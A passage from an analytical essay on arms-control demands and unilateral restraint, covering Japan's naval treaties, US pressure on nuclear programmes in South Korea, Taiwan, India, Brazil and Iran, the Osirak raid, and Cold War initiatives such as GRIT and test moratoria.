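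In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died the following August. Opposition to the treaties later spread well beyond the navy. In July 1934 the Imperial Bar Association publicly called for Japan to end the Washington treaty in its *Statement on Washington Naval Treaty*. That year Japan asked Britain and the United States for naval ceilings equal to theirs, and they refused. On 29 December Japan gave formal notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty (EBSCO), and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

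### The Depression and Manchuria

Asada traces this outcome mainly to the revolt that Kato Kanji began in Washington. He cites Saito Makoto, the prime minister in 1933, who blamed the navy's turmoil on Kato Kanji's hostility to his old chief's policy. Ernest May, in the foreword to the same book, instead argues that the international arrangements of the 1920s all depended on North American prosperity and collapsed once it ended. Goldstein and Maurer argue that Japan's actions in Manchuria proved how flimsy the agreements on Asia had been.

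Japanese opposition to the unequal ratio predated both the Depression and the invasion of Manchuria in September 1931. By 1922 it had a leader, a following in the Naval General Staff and a grievance. But Kato Tomosaburo overruled it in 1921, and Hamaguchi did so in 1930. If an unequal ratio had been enough to end the treaty, Japan would probably have left in the 1920s.

The Depression weakened the civilian politicians who had defended naval limits, but it also made Japan poorer, and a poorer country has more reason to avoid an arms race. Kato Tomosaburo had wanted a treaty for that reason. The army's conquest of Manchuria probably mattered more. It put Japan in open conflict with American policy in China and with the League of Nations, which made a navy able to keep the American fleet away more valuable. The battleship ratio did not cause the invasion, so this reason for leaving the treaty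 cannot be blamed on the treaty itself.

The opposition resented the unequal ratio, which helps explain why it was already organised, but the Depression and Manchuria better explain why it won when it did. Equal limits would have deprived Kato Kanji of his best slogan, but they would also have given Japan control of the western Pacific, and no American government was likely to agree to them.

### A refused request and a resented treaty

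Britain's requests had no measurable effect on German naval building, while the Washington treaty stopped Japanese battleship construction for nearly fifteen years. Tone does not explain the difference, because Hughes's proposal was public, unequal and made without warning to the delegates, and was at least as likely to offend as Campbell-Bannerman's article.

The target's expectations of what would happen without an agreement probably mattered more. Kato Tomosaburo was sure that Japan would lose a naval race. German naval leaders had already lost theirs but struggled until 1914 to admit it. The terms differed too. Churchill offered to give up five British ships if Germany gave up three, which would have saved Germany money but left Britain as far ahead as before. Hughes offered Japan a weaker American position in the Pacific as well as savings. Japan also sent an admiral to Washington who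 could overrule other admirals, while the head of the German navy was the leading opponent of limits and had the Kaiser's support.

Battleship numbers are weak evidence that the treaty backfired. Japan completed only two new battleships after the treaty expired, and it never came close to the sixteen modern capital ships of the eight-eight plan. The political damage was more serious. Osumi Mineo, who became navy minister in 1933, forced out senior officers who had supported the treaties, including Yamanashi Katsunoshin and Hori Teikichi. These officers could have told a later cabinet, with professional authority, that the limits were in Japan's own interest.

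## Nuclear programmes under outside pressure

Germany did not depend on Britain for protection or steel, so Churchill had little to bargain with except British ships. By contrast, some governments that considered nuclear weapons in the 1970s relied on the United States for troops, loans and reactor fuel when it asked them to stop. Miller's statistics suggest that such dependence deterred governments from starting programmes. Individual cases show how demands affected programmes that already existed.

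A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, while enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations can use the products of both, so a government can usually call either kind of plant civilian. A demand to close one can look like an attempt to hold back the country's industry.

| Case | Who asked, and how openly | Leverage and terms | What the programme did |
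|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | United States and Canada, mostly in secret | Reactor loans, the alliance, French supply; civil nuclear help on offer | Cancelled a plutonium plant, later suspended weapons work |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | United States, mostly in secret | American protection and nuclear cooperation | Promised three times to stop, but continued some work |
| Taiwan, 1988 | United States, in secret | The same, plus an informer inside the programme | Shut its research reactor |
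| India, 1995 | United States, in private until the press found out | Economic sanctions | Did not test |
| India, 1996 | Treaty negotiators, in public | Unspecified later measures; no disarmament timetable | Refused the treaty, tested in 1998 |
| Brazil, 1977 | United States, in public | Little, since West Germany kept selling | Kept the contract, later began secret enrichment |
| Iran, 2003 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and three European governments, in public | Referral to the Security Council; talks on trade and technology | Suspended enrichment for about two years |
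| Iran, 2013–15 | Six powers, at first in secret | Oil and banking sanctions; some enrichment allowed | Removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges |

The sender had the most leverage over South Korea and Taiwan, and it also kept its demands on them mostly secret. Comparing these two cases with the others therefore can't show whether leverage or secrecy did more to win compliance.

### South Korea's French plant

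President Park Chung-hee authorised work on a nuclear weapon in December 1974. He had begun to doubt American protection after the United States decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. To obtain plutonium, his government signed a contract with a French company in April 1975 for a small reprocessing plant. *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) contains the American records of the effort to stop the programme.

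The United States approached South Korea's nuclear suppliers first. Canada was selling South Korea a power reactor and made ratification of the NPT a condition of the sale. French officials said they would not object to losing the reprocessing contract if someone covered the company's costs. Later that summer, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korean ministers to cancel the contract. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a White House staff memorandum by Lodal and Elliott, describes his draft instructions, which put at risk a pending American loan for South Korea's second power reactor. Sneider could also offer support for a plant that several countries in the region would share.

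The South Koreans refused, in large part because they objected to unequal treatment. They asked why Washington was singling out Korea when Japan, which had not yet ratified the NPT, was buying a much larger plant from France. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". Officials at the Korean atomic research institute also showed some resentment and questioned whether the United States could shut their country out of a legitimate part of the nuclear business. Although the talks were private, the people who took part in them still put up nationalist resistance.

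The same officials were also bargaining. In October 1975 the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons. The Americans replied that in a year of uninterrupted work it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called the point "devastating" and admitted that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted. In November, Habib and Lord (1975) told the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, in *Korean Reprocessing* that Seoul still planned to go ahead. They suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing and recommended more pressure, keeping a moratorium in reserve to let Park save face.

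*The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) argues that Park's government was willing to give up the plant in return for concessions and held out for more than a year to get better ones. In December, Seoul asked for "concrete information" about the nuclear aid it would get if it cancelled, according to *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (The Diplomat, 2023). In January, a deputy prime minister told Sneider that his government had come a long way towards reversing its position but needed more time and American assurances (US State Department, *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, 1976). Seoul cancelled the contract that month.

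By then the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was withholding approval for the plant, and Choi and Lee think Seoul gave up when it realised that France would not deliver. Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister agreed that the allies had dealt a "knockout blow", according to HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Denying Seoul the plant therefore deserves much of the credit, but the denial and the American demand that Seoul cancel depended on each other. Giscard faced opponents at home who wanted to export nuclear technology, and he had asked Washington to persuade Seoul to cancel so that he would not have to break the contract himself.

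The pressure was partly public. In June 1975 Park told the Washington Post that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. According to a US State Department cable, officials persuaded two members of Congress to postpone hearings on the reactor loan, but a senator publicly attacked the French sale. Park could still back down more easily than a leader who had promised his voters a bomb, because he officially denied wanting one.

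Park Chung Hee suspended South Korea's entire nuclear weapons project in December 1976. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, attribute this to American threats to the alliance and shows of commitment, including a huge military display that August after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers. They also quote a 1978 CIA report that gives another reason, the project's poor performance. Squabbling and incompetence had plagued the warhead team, which had made little progress, so Park was giving up less than he had hoped to build.

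South Korea's missile engineers resumed work in September 1977. That January, the new American president, Jimmy Carter, had ordered a plan to withdraw nuclear weapons from South Korea, and he also intended to withdraw ground troops. In 1978 the CIA found no sign that Seoul had resumed designing warheads or seeking plutonium. The partial revival followed a weaker American guarantee, not a new demand for restraint. Lodal and Elliott had warned in 1975 that cancelling the French plant would not remove South Korea's basic reasons for wanting the bomb. Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, scrapped the rest of the programme in 1981, when he needed American support for his regime.

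### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan agreed to American demands more readily than South Korea did but was worse at keeping its promises. Some influential Taiwanese opposed a bomb early on. In 1967 the physicist Wu Ta-you persuaded President Chiang Kai-shek to reject a defence ministry plan to produce plutonium, and some in the military later called him a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But research continued, and Taiwan bought a Canadian reactor of the same model India used to make plutonium for its first nuclear test.

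*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) documents three rounds of American pressure. In September 1976, after the United States found evidence that Taiwan was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology, the Taiwanese government promised in writing to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Four months later, inspectors discovered a hidden exit in the reactor's fuel pond that staff could have used to remove fuel. The United States demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor and redirect its research towards electric power. According to *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr 2007), the State Department even drafted the reply it wanted from the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo.

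Chiang accepted the basic demands in April 1977. In 1978 another American team saw signs of secret enrichment work, and he had to promise again that Taiwan had no intention of developing nuclear weapons. He plainly felt humiliated, and complained that the United States was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he gave way each time.

His scientists did not entirely stop. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a programme that by the mid-1980s aimed to bring Taiwan within three to six months of being able to build a weapon. The United States learned about it partly from Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the main nuclear research institute. Chang says in the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* that the CIA contacted him in 1982 and then met him every two or three months.

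In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration used the opportunity to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui, according to ABC 17 News. American officials found a shielded laboratory that violated Taiwan's earlier promises and insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut the research reactor. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Anyone who relied on Chiang's public declaration would have concluded that Taiwan had fully complied with the 1976 demand twelve years before it did.

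Burr's records contain no sign that Taiwan did more nuclear work because Washington objected to it. Taiwan more likely persisted because the United States, while asking for restraint, was preparing to recognise the government in Beijing and end the defence treaty that made restraint safe for Taiwan. Burr thinks the pressure worked because Taiwan depended on American protection, and that secrecy may have helped by giving Chiang less reason to worry about public opinion.

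### India, from a shelved test to five explosions

India had no American guarantee to lose. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which it called peaceful, then did not test again for over twenty years while refusing to join the NPT. Under the treaty, only the five countries that had tested before 1967 count as nuclear powers. In May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Later that year American satellites photographed preparations at India's test site. In December the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, took the evidence privately to the office of the prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, and President Bill Clinton telephoned Rao. American law required heavy sanctions on India if it tested, and India had almost run out of foreign currency in 1991. The New York Times reported the preparations the same month, so the pressure soon became public. But Rao's government denied planning a test, so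 he could drop the plan without appearing to yield to outside pressure.

The American approach probably delayed a test, though Rao may already have been hesitating because of the economic damage. His rival Atal Bihari Vajpayee later said Rao had told him in 1996 that the bomb was ready. Indian engineers also learned from the approach what the satellites could detect, and in 1998 they hid their work well enough to surprise the CIA.

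India also faced a public demand to join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and was offered less for agreeing. The treaty, which negotiators were drafting in Geneva, prohibits all nuclear explosions. India had long supported a ban but wanted the nuclear powers to accept a timetable for disarmament in return. They would not, and in June 1996 India announced that it could not sign. The negotiators then wrote a clause under which the treaty would enter into force only after 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it. If any of the 44 had not ratified after three years, the countries that had could meet to consider how to speed up ratification.

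Indian diplomats saw the clause as an attempt to coerce a sovereign state that had already declined to join. Their chief negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, said India would not sign, "not now, nor later". India's refusal predated the clause, which added a dispute over sovereignty to the existing one over disarmament.

After India's tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to Vajpayee, argued in the Foreign Affairs article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that decades of restraint had gained India nothing, while the NPT's extension had made the privileges of five countries permanent. If nuclear weapons made those countries safer, he saw no reason India should go without them. His argument was about rank, much like Kato Kanji's complaint about the naval ratio. But Singh was defending a decision his government had already made, and in his letter to Clinton after the first tests, Vajpayee put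 more weight on the danger from China and Pakistan.

Vajpayee's Bharatiya Janata Party had wanted a bomb for decades, and its 1998 manifesto promised to exercise the nuclear option. Comparing the records of successive governments helps to separate the party's influence from the treaty's.

| Government | Outside pressure at the time | Decision on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Rao, until May 1996 | American approach of December 1995 | Prepared a test but did not carry it out |
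| Vajpayee, for 13 days in May 1996 | Treaty talks, before the clause naming India | Reportedly ordered a test but lost office |
| Deve Gowda, then Gujral, June 1996 to March 1998 | The clause and its three-year deadline | Rejected the treaty and did not test |
| Vajpayee, from March 1998 | The same clause and deadline | Tested within two months |

Two governments faced the clause and did not test, while Vajpayee reportedly tried to test before the clause existed. The change of government therefore explains the tests better than the demand does. The political scientist Jacques Hymans reaches a similar conclusion in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He attributes decisions to build the bomb to a rare kind of leader, including Vajpayee, who combines strong national pride with fear of a particular enemy. On this view, nationalism mattered a great deal in 1998, but Vajpayee's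 nationalism long predated the test-ban negotiations.

The treaty may still have affected the timing. Any government that might want to test has a reason to do so before a ban, whether or not it feels insulted. France carried out six tests in 1995 and 1996 and then signed the treaty. India's preparations in 1995 may have had the same motive. After its own tests in 1998, India still refused to sign but announced that it would conduct no more tests, voluntarily accepting the treaty's main restriction.

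### Brazil and Argentina

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. In its first weeks in office, in 1977, the Carter administration began asking both governments to drop the enrichment and reprocessing technology from the deal, but they refused. Brazil's military rulers presented the contract as a route to energy independence, and many of their civilian opponents supported them on this issue. In March 1977 President Ernesto Geisel also ended a 25-year-old military agreement with the United States, although his immediate complaint was an American report on human rights in Brazil.

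The request was similar to the one Seoul had accepted a year earlier, but Brazil had no American troops defending its border. West Germany also kept its contract with Brazil, whereas France had backed out of its contract with South Korea. Carter had criticised the Brazilian deal during his election campaign, so a retreat by Brazil would have looked like a concession to him.

American pressure may have backfired in Brazil. By about 1979 the country's armed forces had begun a secret enrichment programme outside international inspection, and in 1987 the government announced that the programme had succeeded. But Brazil had other reasons to start one, because the German enrichment process was unproven, the German contract came with inspections, and its rival Argentina had a more advanced nuclear industry. American pressure probably added to these reasons by making foreign supply look unreliable.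 Argentina started building its own secret enrichment plant in 1978, the year a new American law threatened to cut off fuel to countries that refused full inspection. Both cases are therefore better evidence of how countries react to losing foreign supply, or fearing its loss, than of how they react to being asked to stop.

Both governments also rejected the NPT as discriminatory. Yet in July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and to set up a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. In December they also accepted full IAEA inspections, which they had resisted for years when outsiders demanded them.

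Argentina and Brazil had built up to this in small steps, much as in Osgood's scheme of graduated concessions. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. In 1983 Argentina told Brazil's president about its enrichment plant before announcing it publicly, and later in the decade the two countries' presidents visited each other's once-secret plants. The terms were also the same for both countries, so neither government had to accept a lower status.

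Reciprocity was one of several reasons Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection. The two countries settled a dispute over hydroelectric dams in 1979, and civilian presidents replaced military ones in 1983 and 1985. The new presidents wanted control over their armed forces, and heavy foreign debts gave them another reason to save money. The case shows that a government can object to inspection as an affront to its sovereignty and later accept it from a rival that submits to the same treatment. It does not prove that inspection would have come sooner without American pressure. That pressure may even have given the rivals a shared grievance, since Argentina sided with Brazil against the United States in 1977. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

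### Iran

Burr doubted in 2007 that the methods used on Taiwan would work on Iran. The United States had no security relationship with Tehran to exploit, the dispute was already before the Security Council, and much of the Iranian public supported a right to a nuclear programme. An experiment by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010) found that a minority held it sacred and disliked a deal more when it included material rewards.

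Iran nevertheless held back twice after foreign pressure. European negotiators described the 2003 suspension of enrichment as voluntary and temporary, so Iran did not have to give up its claimed right to enrich uranium. In August 2005 they asked for a binding commitment not to enrich, in return for trade and help with civil reactors. Iran called the offer an insult and resumed converting uranium within days. A more hard-line president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had just taken office, but the outgoing government had already announced the decision to resume.

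From 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran fully suspend uranium enrichment, and imposed sanctions. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 enrichment centrifuges, compared with fewer than 200 in early 2003. But the plant at Natanz that inspectors first visited in February 2003 had room for about 50,000, so Iran was still well short of its own earlier design. Iran had at most defied the demands, rather than expanded its plans because of them. Sanctions and sabotage may have slowed the work.

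Iran held back again after the United States stopped insisting on zero enrichment. American and Iranian officials held secret talks in Oman, and in July 2015 Iran signed an agreement with six powers. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran cut its centrifuges by about two-thirds and limited enrichment to 3.67%, compared with roughly 90% for weapons. Sanctions on its oil exports and the election of a more moderate president in 2013 also made a deal more likely, and we can't tell from this case which change mattered most. But Iran had refused for seven years to stop enrichment altogether, and it accepted a cap that let it keep part of its programme.

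| Date | What outsiders did | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–13 | Demanded a full suspension and imposed sanctions | Expanded enrichment |
| July 2015 | Agreed to limited enrichment and sanctions relief | Removed centrifuges and kept to the limits |
| May 2018 | Broke the assurance, as the United States left and restored sanctions | Kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step |
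| November 2020 to April 2021 | Used force, killing a leading nuclear scientist and sabotaging Natanz | Enriched to 20%, then to 60% |
| June 2025 | Used force, bombing enrichment plants | Lost most known enrichment capacity and shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

When Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. In terms of the earlier model, r, the probability of punishment despite compliance, had risen to nearly 1. His administration then demanded more, including an end to all enrichment. Iran waited a year while European governments tried and failed to make up for the lost trade. From mid-2019 it exceeded one limit after another, saying each time that it would reverse the step if it got the promised relief. The rise in enrichment therefore shows what can happen when a sender punishes a target that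 has complied, but it is poor evidence that the original demand was a mistake.

The later increases are harder to attribute. In December 2020, days after assassins killed the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%. The government announced enrichment to 60% two days after the sabotage at Natanz in April 2021. The timing suggests retaliation, but Iran also had an interest in accumulating something to trade, because Joe Biden had just replaced Trump and wanted to revive the agreement. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA thinks would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

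On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The vote may have prompted the announcement but not the construction, since an enrichment plant takes more than a day to build. The agency planned to inspect the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing that day, and over twelve days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

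Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 28 October the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no work since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. In November the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

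On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the IAEA could not return to the sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was permanently over. He suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. In a message to the agency, Iran also cited Trump's public threats to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, which draws on an Associated Press story. Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*.

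Wounded pride may have contributed to this refusal, but a government that expects more air raids also has a practical reason not to reveal what survived the last ones. The strikes greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium. Outsiders cannot judge whether they also strengthened the government's wish for a bomb. The lack of visible rebuilding is only mildly reassuring while the uranium and the Isfahan plant remain unaccounted for.

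### Scientists under pressure, and the bombing of Osirak

A demand can affect a programme through its staff as well as its budget. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans argues that building a bomb requires scientists and engineers who are committed to the work and whose superiors let them do it without interference. Many authoritarian leaders instead set impossible deadlines or play teams off against each other. Their experts lose motivation, and even a well-funded programme can make little progress for years.

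Hymans warns that heavy-handed foreign pressure can rescue such a programme. Scientists who had lost faith in their rulers may set aside their complaints and work harder when outsiders threaten the project. A demand could therefore backfire even if the government spends no more on the programme. He thinks contact with foreign laboratories can have the opposite effect. In Yugoslavia, he argues, international cooperation on civil nuclear energy gave scientists attractive careers elsewhere and weakened the bomb project.

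The South Korean case supports part of this argument. According to Hayes and Moon, Park refused to delegate oversight of the weapons project, which was then poorly managed. The nuclear scientists who resented the American demand had trained in the United States and wanted to keep close ties with it. Washington was also offering them more civil nuclear work. Neither Burr nor Hayes and Moon report that the scientists worked harder on the bomb afterwards. In Taiwan, Chang came to believe that someone had to stop the weapons programme, and he helped the Americans do it. One informer is little evidence about morale across an institute, but his case shows that foreign pressure does not always unite scientists behind their government.

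There is better evidence that bombing can strengthen a state's commitment to its nuclear programme. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had supplied. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to compare the country's nuclear work before and after the raid. Before the raid, Iraqi scientists had explored routes to a weapon, but they had no organised weapons programme and little consistent support from the leadership. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it.

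After the raid, Saddam Hussein approved a secret weapons programme and gave it far more people and money. He put it under Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist his regime had been detaining. The programme turned to enrichment, which was easier to hide from inspectors and aircraft but slower and technically harder. The raid set back one route to a bomb but made Iraq much more determined to find another, so Braut-Hegghammer calls its effects mixed.

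This is close to the kind of evidence that would establish a backfire, because Iraq's leaders had not committed themselves to a weapons programme before the raid and did so soon afterwards. The war with Iran, which began in September 1980, is another possible cause, but Iraq had fought for almost nine months before the Israeli raid without starting a weapons programme. An Iranian air attack on the same site early in the war, which did little damage, had not led to one either.

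Osirak was a military attack, however, so it is little guide to how Iraq would have responded to a diplomatic request. Scholars also disagree about how much the larger programme achieved. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later, when the Gulf War and subsequent inspections ended its efforts. Hymans thinks Iraq was much further away, because Saddam's methods of rule had demoralised the people working on the programme. If Hymans is right, the raid enlarged the programme much more than it brought Iraq closer to a bomb.

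## Cases in which one side held back first

Most of the demands described so far asked a government to give up something that the side making the demand kept, and Indian and Japanese critics complained about this. A state that holds back first gives its rival less to complain about. Britain tried this half-heartedly in 1906, when it cut its battleship orders but kept a large lead. More serious attempts followed during and after the Cold War.

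### Osgood's scheme

The American psychologist Charles Osgood made the best-known case for going first in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called his scheme GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a student disarmament group in October 1961 that the great powers were already set up to respond to each other's build-ups, so they might respond to restraint in kind.

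Under GRIT, a government first announces that it is starting a policy of reducing tension. It then announces a modest step, takes it, and invites its rival to respond in some way. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of Osgood's rules. The steps should vary in field and place, including trade and science as well as weapons, and the rival should not be able to predict the next one before it is announced. They should continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing or causes trouble elsewhere. They should become riskier only as the rival reciprocates. Each step has to be small enough not to endanger the country taking it, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

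The scheme addresses two of the problems with demands. The rival chooses its own response and can present it as its own idea, so it should lose little honour by cooperating. Repetition should also weaken reactive devaluation, because six concessions are harder for officials to explain away as a trick than one.

The obvious objection is that the rival may accept concessions and offer nothing back. In 1980 Osgood published a longer list of rules with much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first, as Sarah Bidgood notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021). She also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival may behave well in small exchanges but cheat when more is at stake, and GRIT raises the stakes with each round.

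### Steps with and without conditions

*Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two other ways for one side to hold back first. Suppose a government wants both sides to take nuclear warheads off their missiles.

- Under GRIT, it removes 50, says that more will follow and invites the rival to do something similar.
- Under tit-for-tat, it removes 50, makes no explicit request and removes more only if the rival does too.
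- Under conditional reciprocity, it offers to remove 100 if the rival removes 100.

If the rival does nothing, a government following GRIT keeps taking conciliatory steps for a while. Under tit-for-tat, it takes no further steps, and under conditional reciprocity, it reverses the step it took.

A conditional step gives the rival the strongest material reason to respond, but it also comes closest to being a demand.

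*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines unilateral initiatives as measures taken "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". But the governments in the seven cases below all asked for something.

| First step | Request that went with it | Rival's response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
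| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, March 1958 | Others to stop too | American and British halt | 7 months |
| Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, June 1963 | No Soviet atmospheric tests, and a treaty | Limited test ban treaty | 8 weeks |
| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | Others to support a British draft treaty | Soviet draft of a similar treaty | 16 months |
| Carter's halt to commercial reprocessing, April 1977 | Others to reconsider plutonium fuel | Main reprocessing countries carried on | No match |
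| Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 | United States to join | American tests continued | No match in 19 months |
| Bush's nuclear withdrawals, September 1991 | A list of similar Soviet steps | Soviet withdrawals | 8 days |
| American pledge on anti-satellite tests, April 2022 | The same pledge from others | Russia and China did not join | No match |

### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1963

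On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons but might resume if the other nuclear powers did not stop too. It had just finished a large series of tests, while the Americans and British were about to begin theirs, so American officials dismissed the announcement as propaganda. The United States and Britain tested through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed at the end of September.

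Public protest over radioactive fallout was growing, and in August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its promise, but he kept it anyway. Neither country tested again for 34 months.

The moratorium ended in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, citing French tests as justification. The United States resumed later that month. Treaty talks had meanwhile stalled over inspections. The way the moratorium ended made later offers harder to believe. In 1985 officials in the Reagan administration still remembered it and were determined "never to be taken in again", according to Jack Matlock, who later became ambassador to Moscow.

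On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed to set up an emergency hotline, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. Khrushchev then accepted in principle a treaty that allowed underground tests. Bunn and Holloway call his acceptance a major concession. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August. In later exchanges, the Soviet Union withdrew about 20,000 troops from East Germany and the United States withdrew about 14,000 from West Germany.

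This is the most encouraging case for Osgood's scheme, but it is unclear how much Kennedy owed to him. Matthew Bunn says in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. A guide to Kennedy's papers lists the book as sent by a man in Ann Arbor, but this doesn't show that the president read it.

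Kennedy's step was also conditional, and private diplomacy had prepared the way. In the same speech he announced that Khrushchev had agreed to talks on a test ban in Moscow. Both countries gave up little, since they had finished long series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and later carried out hundreds of underground tests.

The exchanges were slowing by the autumn, partly because of their success. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that Soviet leaders had begun to offer initiatives of their own, so Washington had to respond or take the blame for ending the thaw. A government that goes first may therefore soon face demands itself. West Germany was also objecting, and an American election was approaching. Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 and the escalation of the war in Vietnam in 1965 ended the remaining cooperation.

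### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons. He restricted American work to defence, ordered plans for disposing of existing stocks and endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty that would also cover chemical weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats noticed signs that the Soviet position was softening, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

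Nixon's government did not much want the biological weapons he had given up. His science advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow, unreliable and unpredictable, with little use on a battlefield. The National Security Council judged their retaliatory value "not great", and the United States could retaliate with its large nuclear arsenal instead. The government kept its chemical weapons, which it valued more. It was also under pressure over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, so the announcement brought it good publicity.

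The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it began building Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to develop new weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspection system that could have exposed the programme, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

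American restraint may not have caused this expansion, since the Soviet programme was decades old and Soviet scientists were urging the leadership to exploit new discoveries in genetics. But the restraint evidently failed to reassure the Soviet military, even though the press reported on the destruction of American stocks and the Soviet health minister visited a converted laboratory. Sergei Rogov, a Russian specialist on the United States, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them. If Soviet officers thought the Americans were hiding a programme, they had a reason to enlarge their own. In that case, a unilateral step could do as much harm as a demand that provokes resistance, even if it offended no one.

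As with Taiwan's promises about reprocessing, formal agreement concealed what the programme was doing. Washington would at least have known about an open refusal. Concealment is harder under a test moratorium because other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion, while they may not detect a hidden laboratory or the training of an AI model.

### Carter and plutonium

On 7 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. He hoped to show that a country could have nuclear power without separating plutonium. The sacrifice was visible because a large private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, was nearly finished. Carter said he was not trying to impose his will on countries that already had reprocessing plants, and he named Japan, France, Britain and West Germany.

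His example did not persuade them. Japan started its Tokai plant that September, Britain approved a large new plant at Windscale in 1978, and France expanded its works at La Hague. Several of these countries had little fuel of their own and hoped plutonium would make them less dependent on imports. The United States had plenty of coal and uranium, so it was asking them to make a larger sacrifice than its own.

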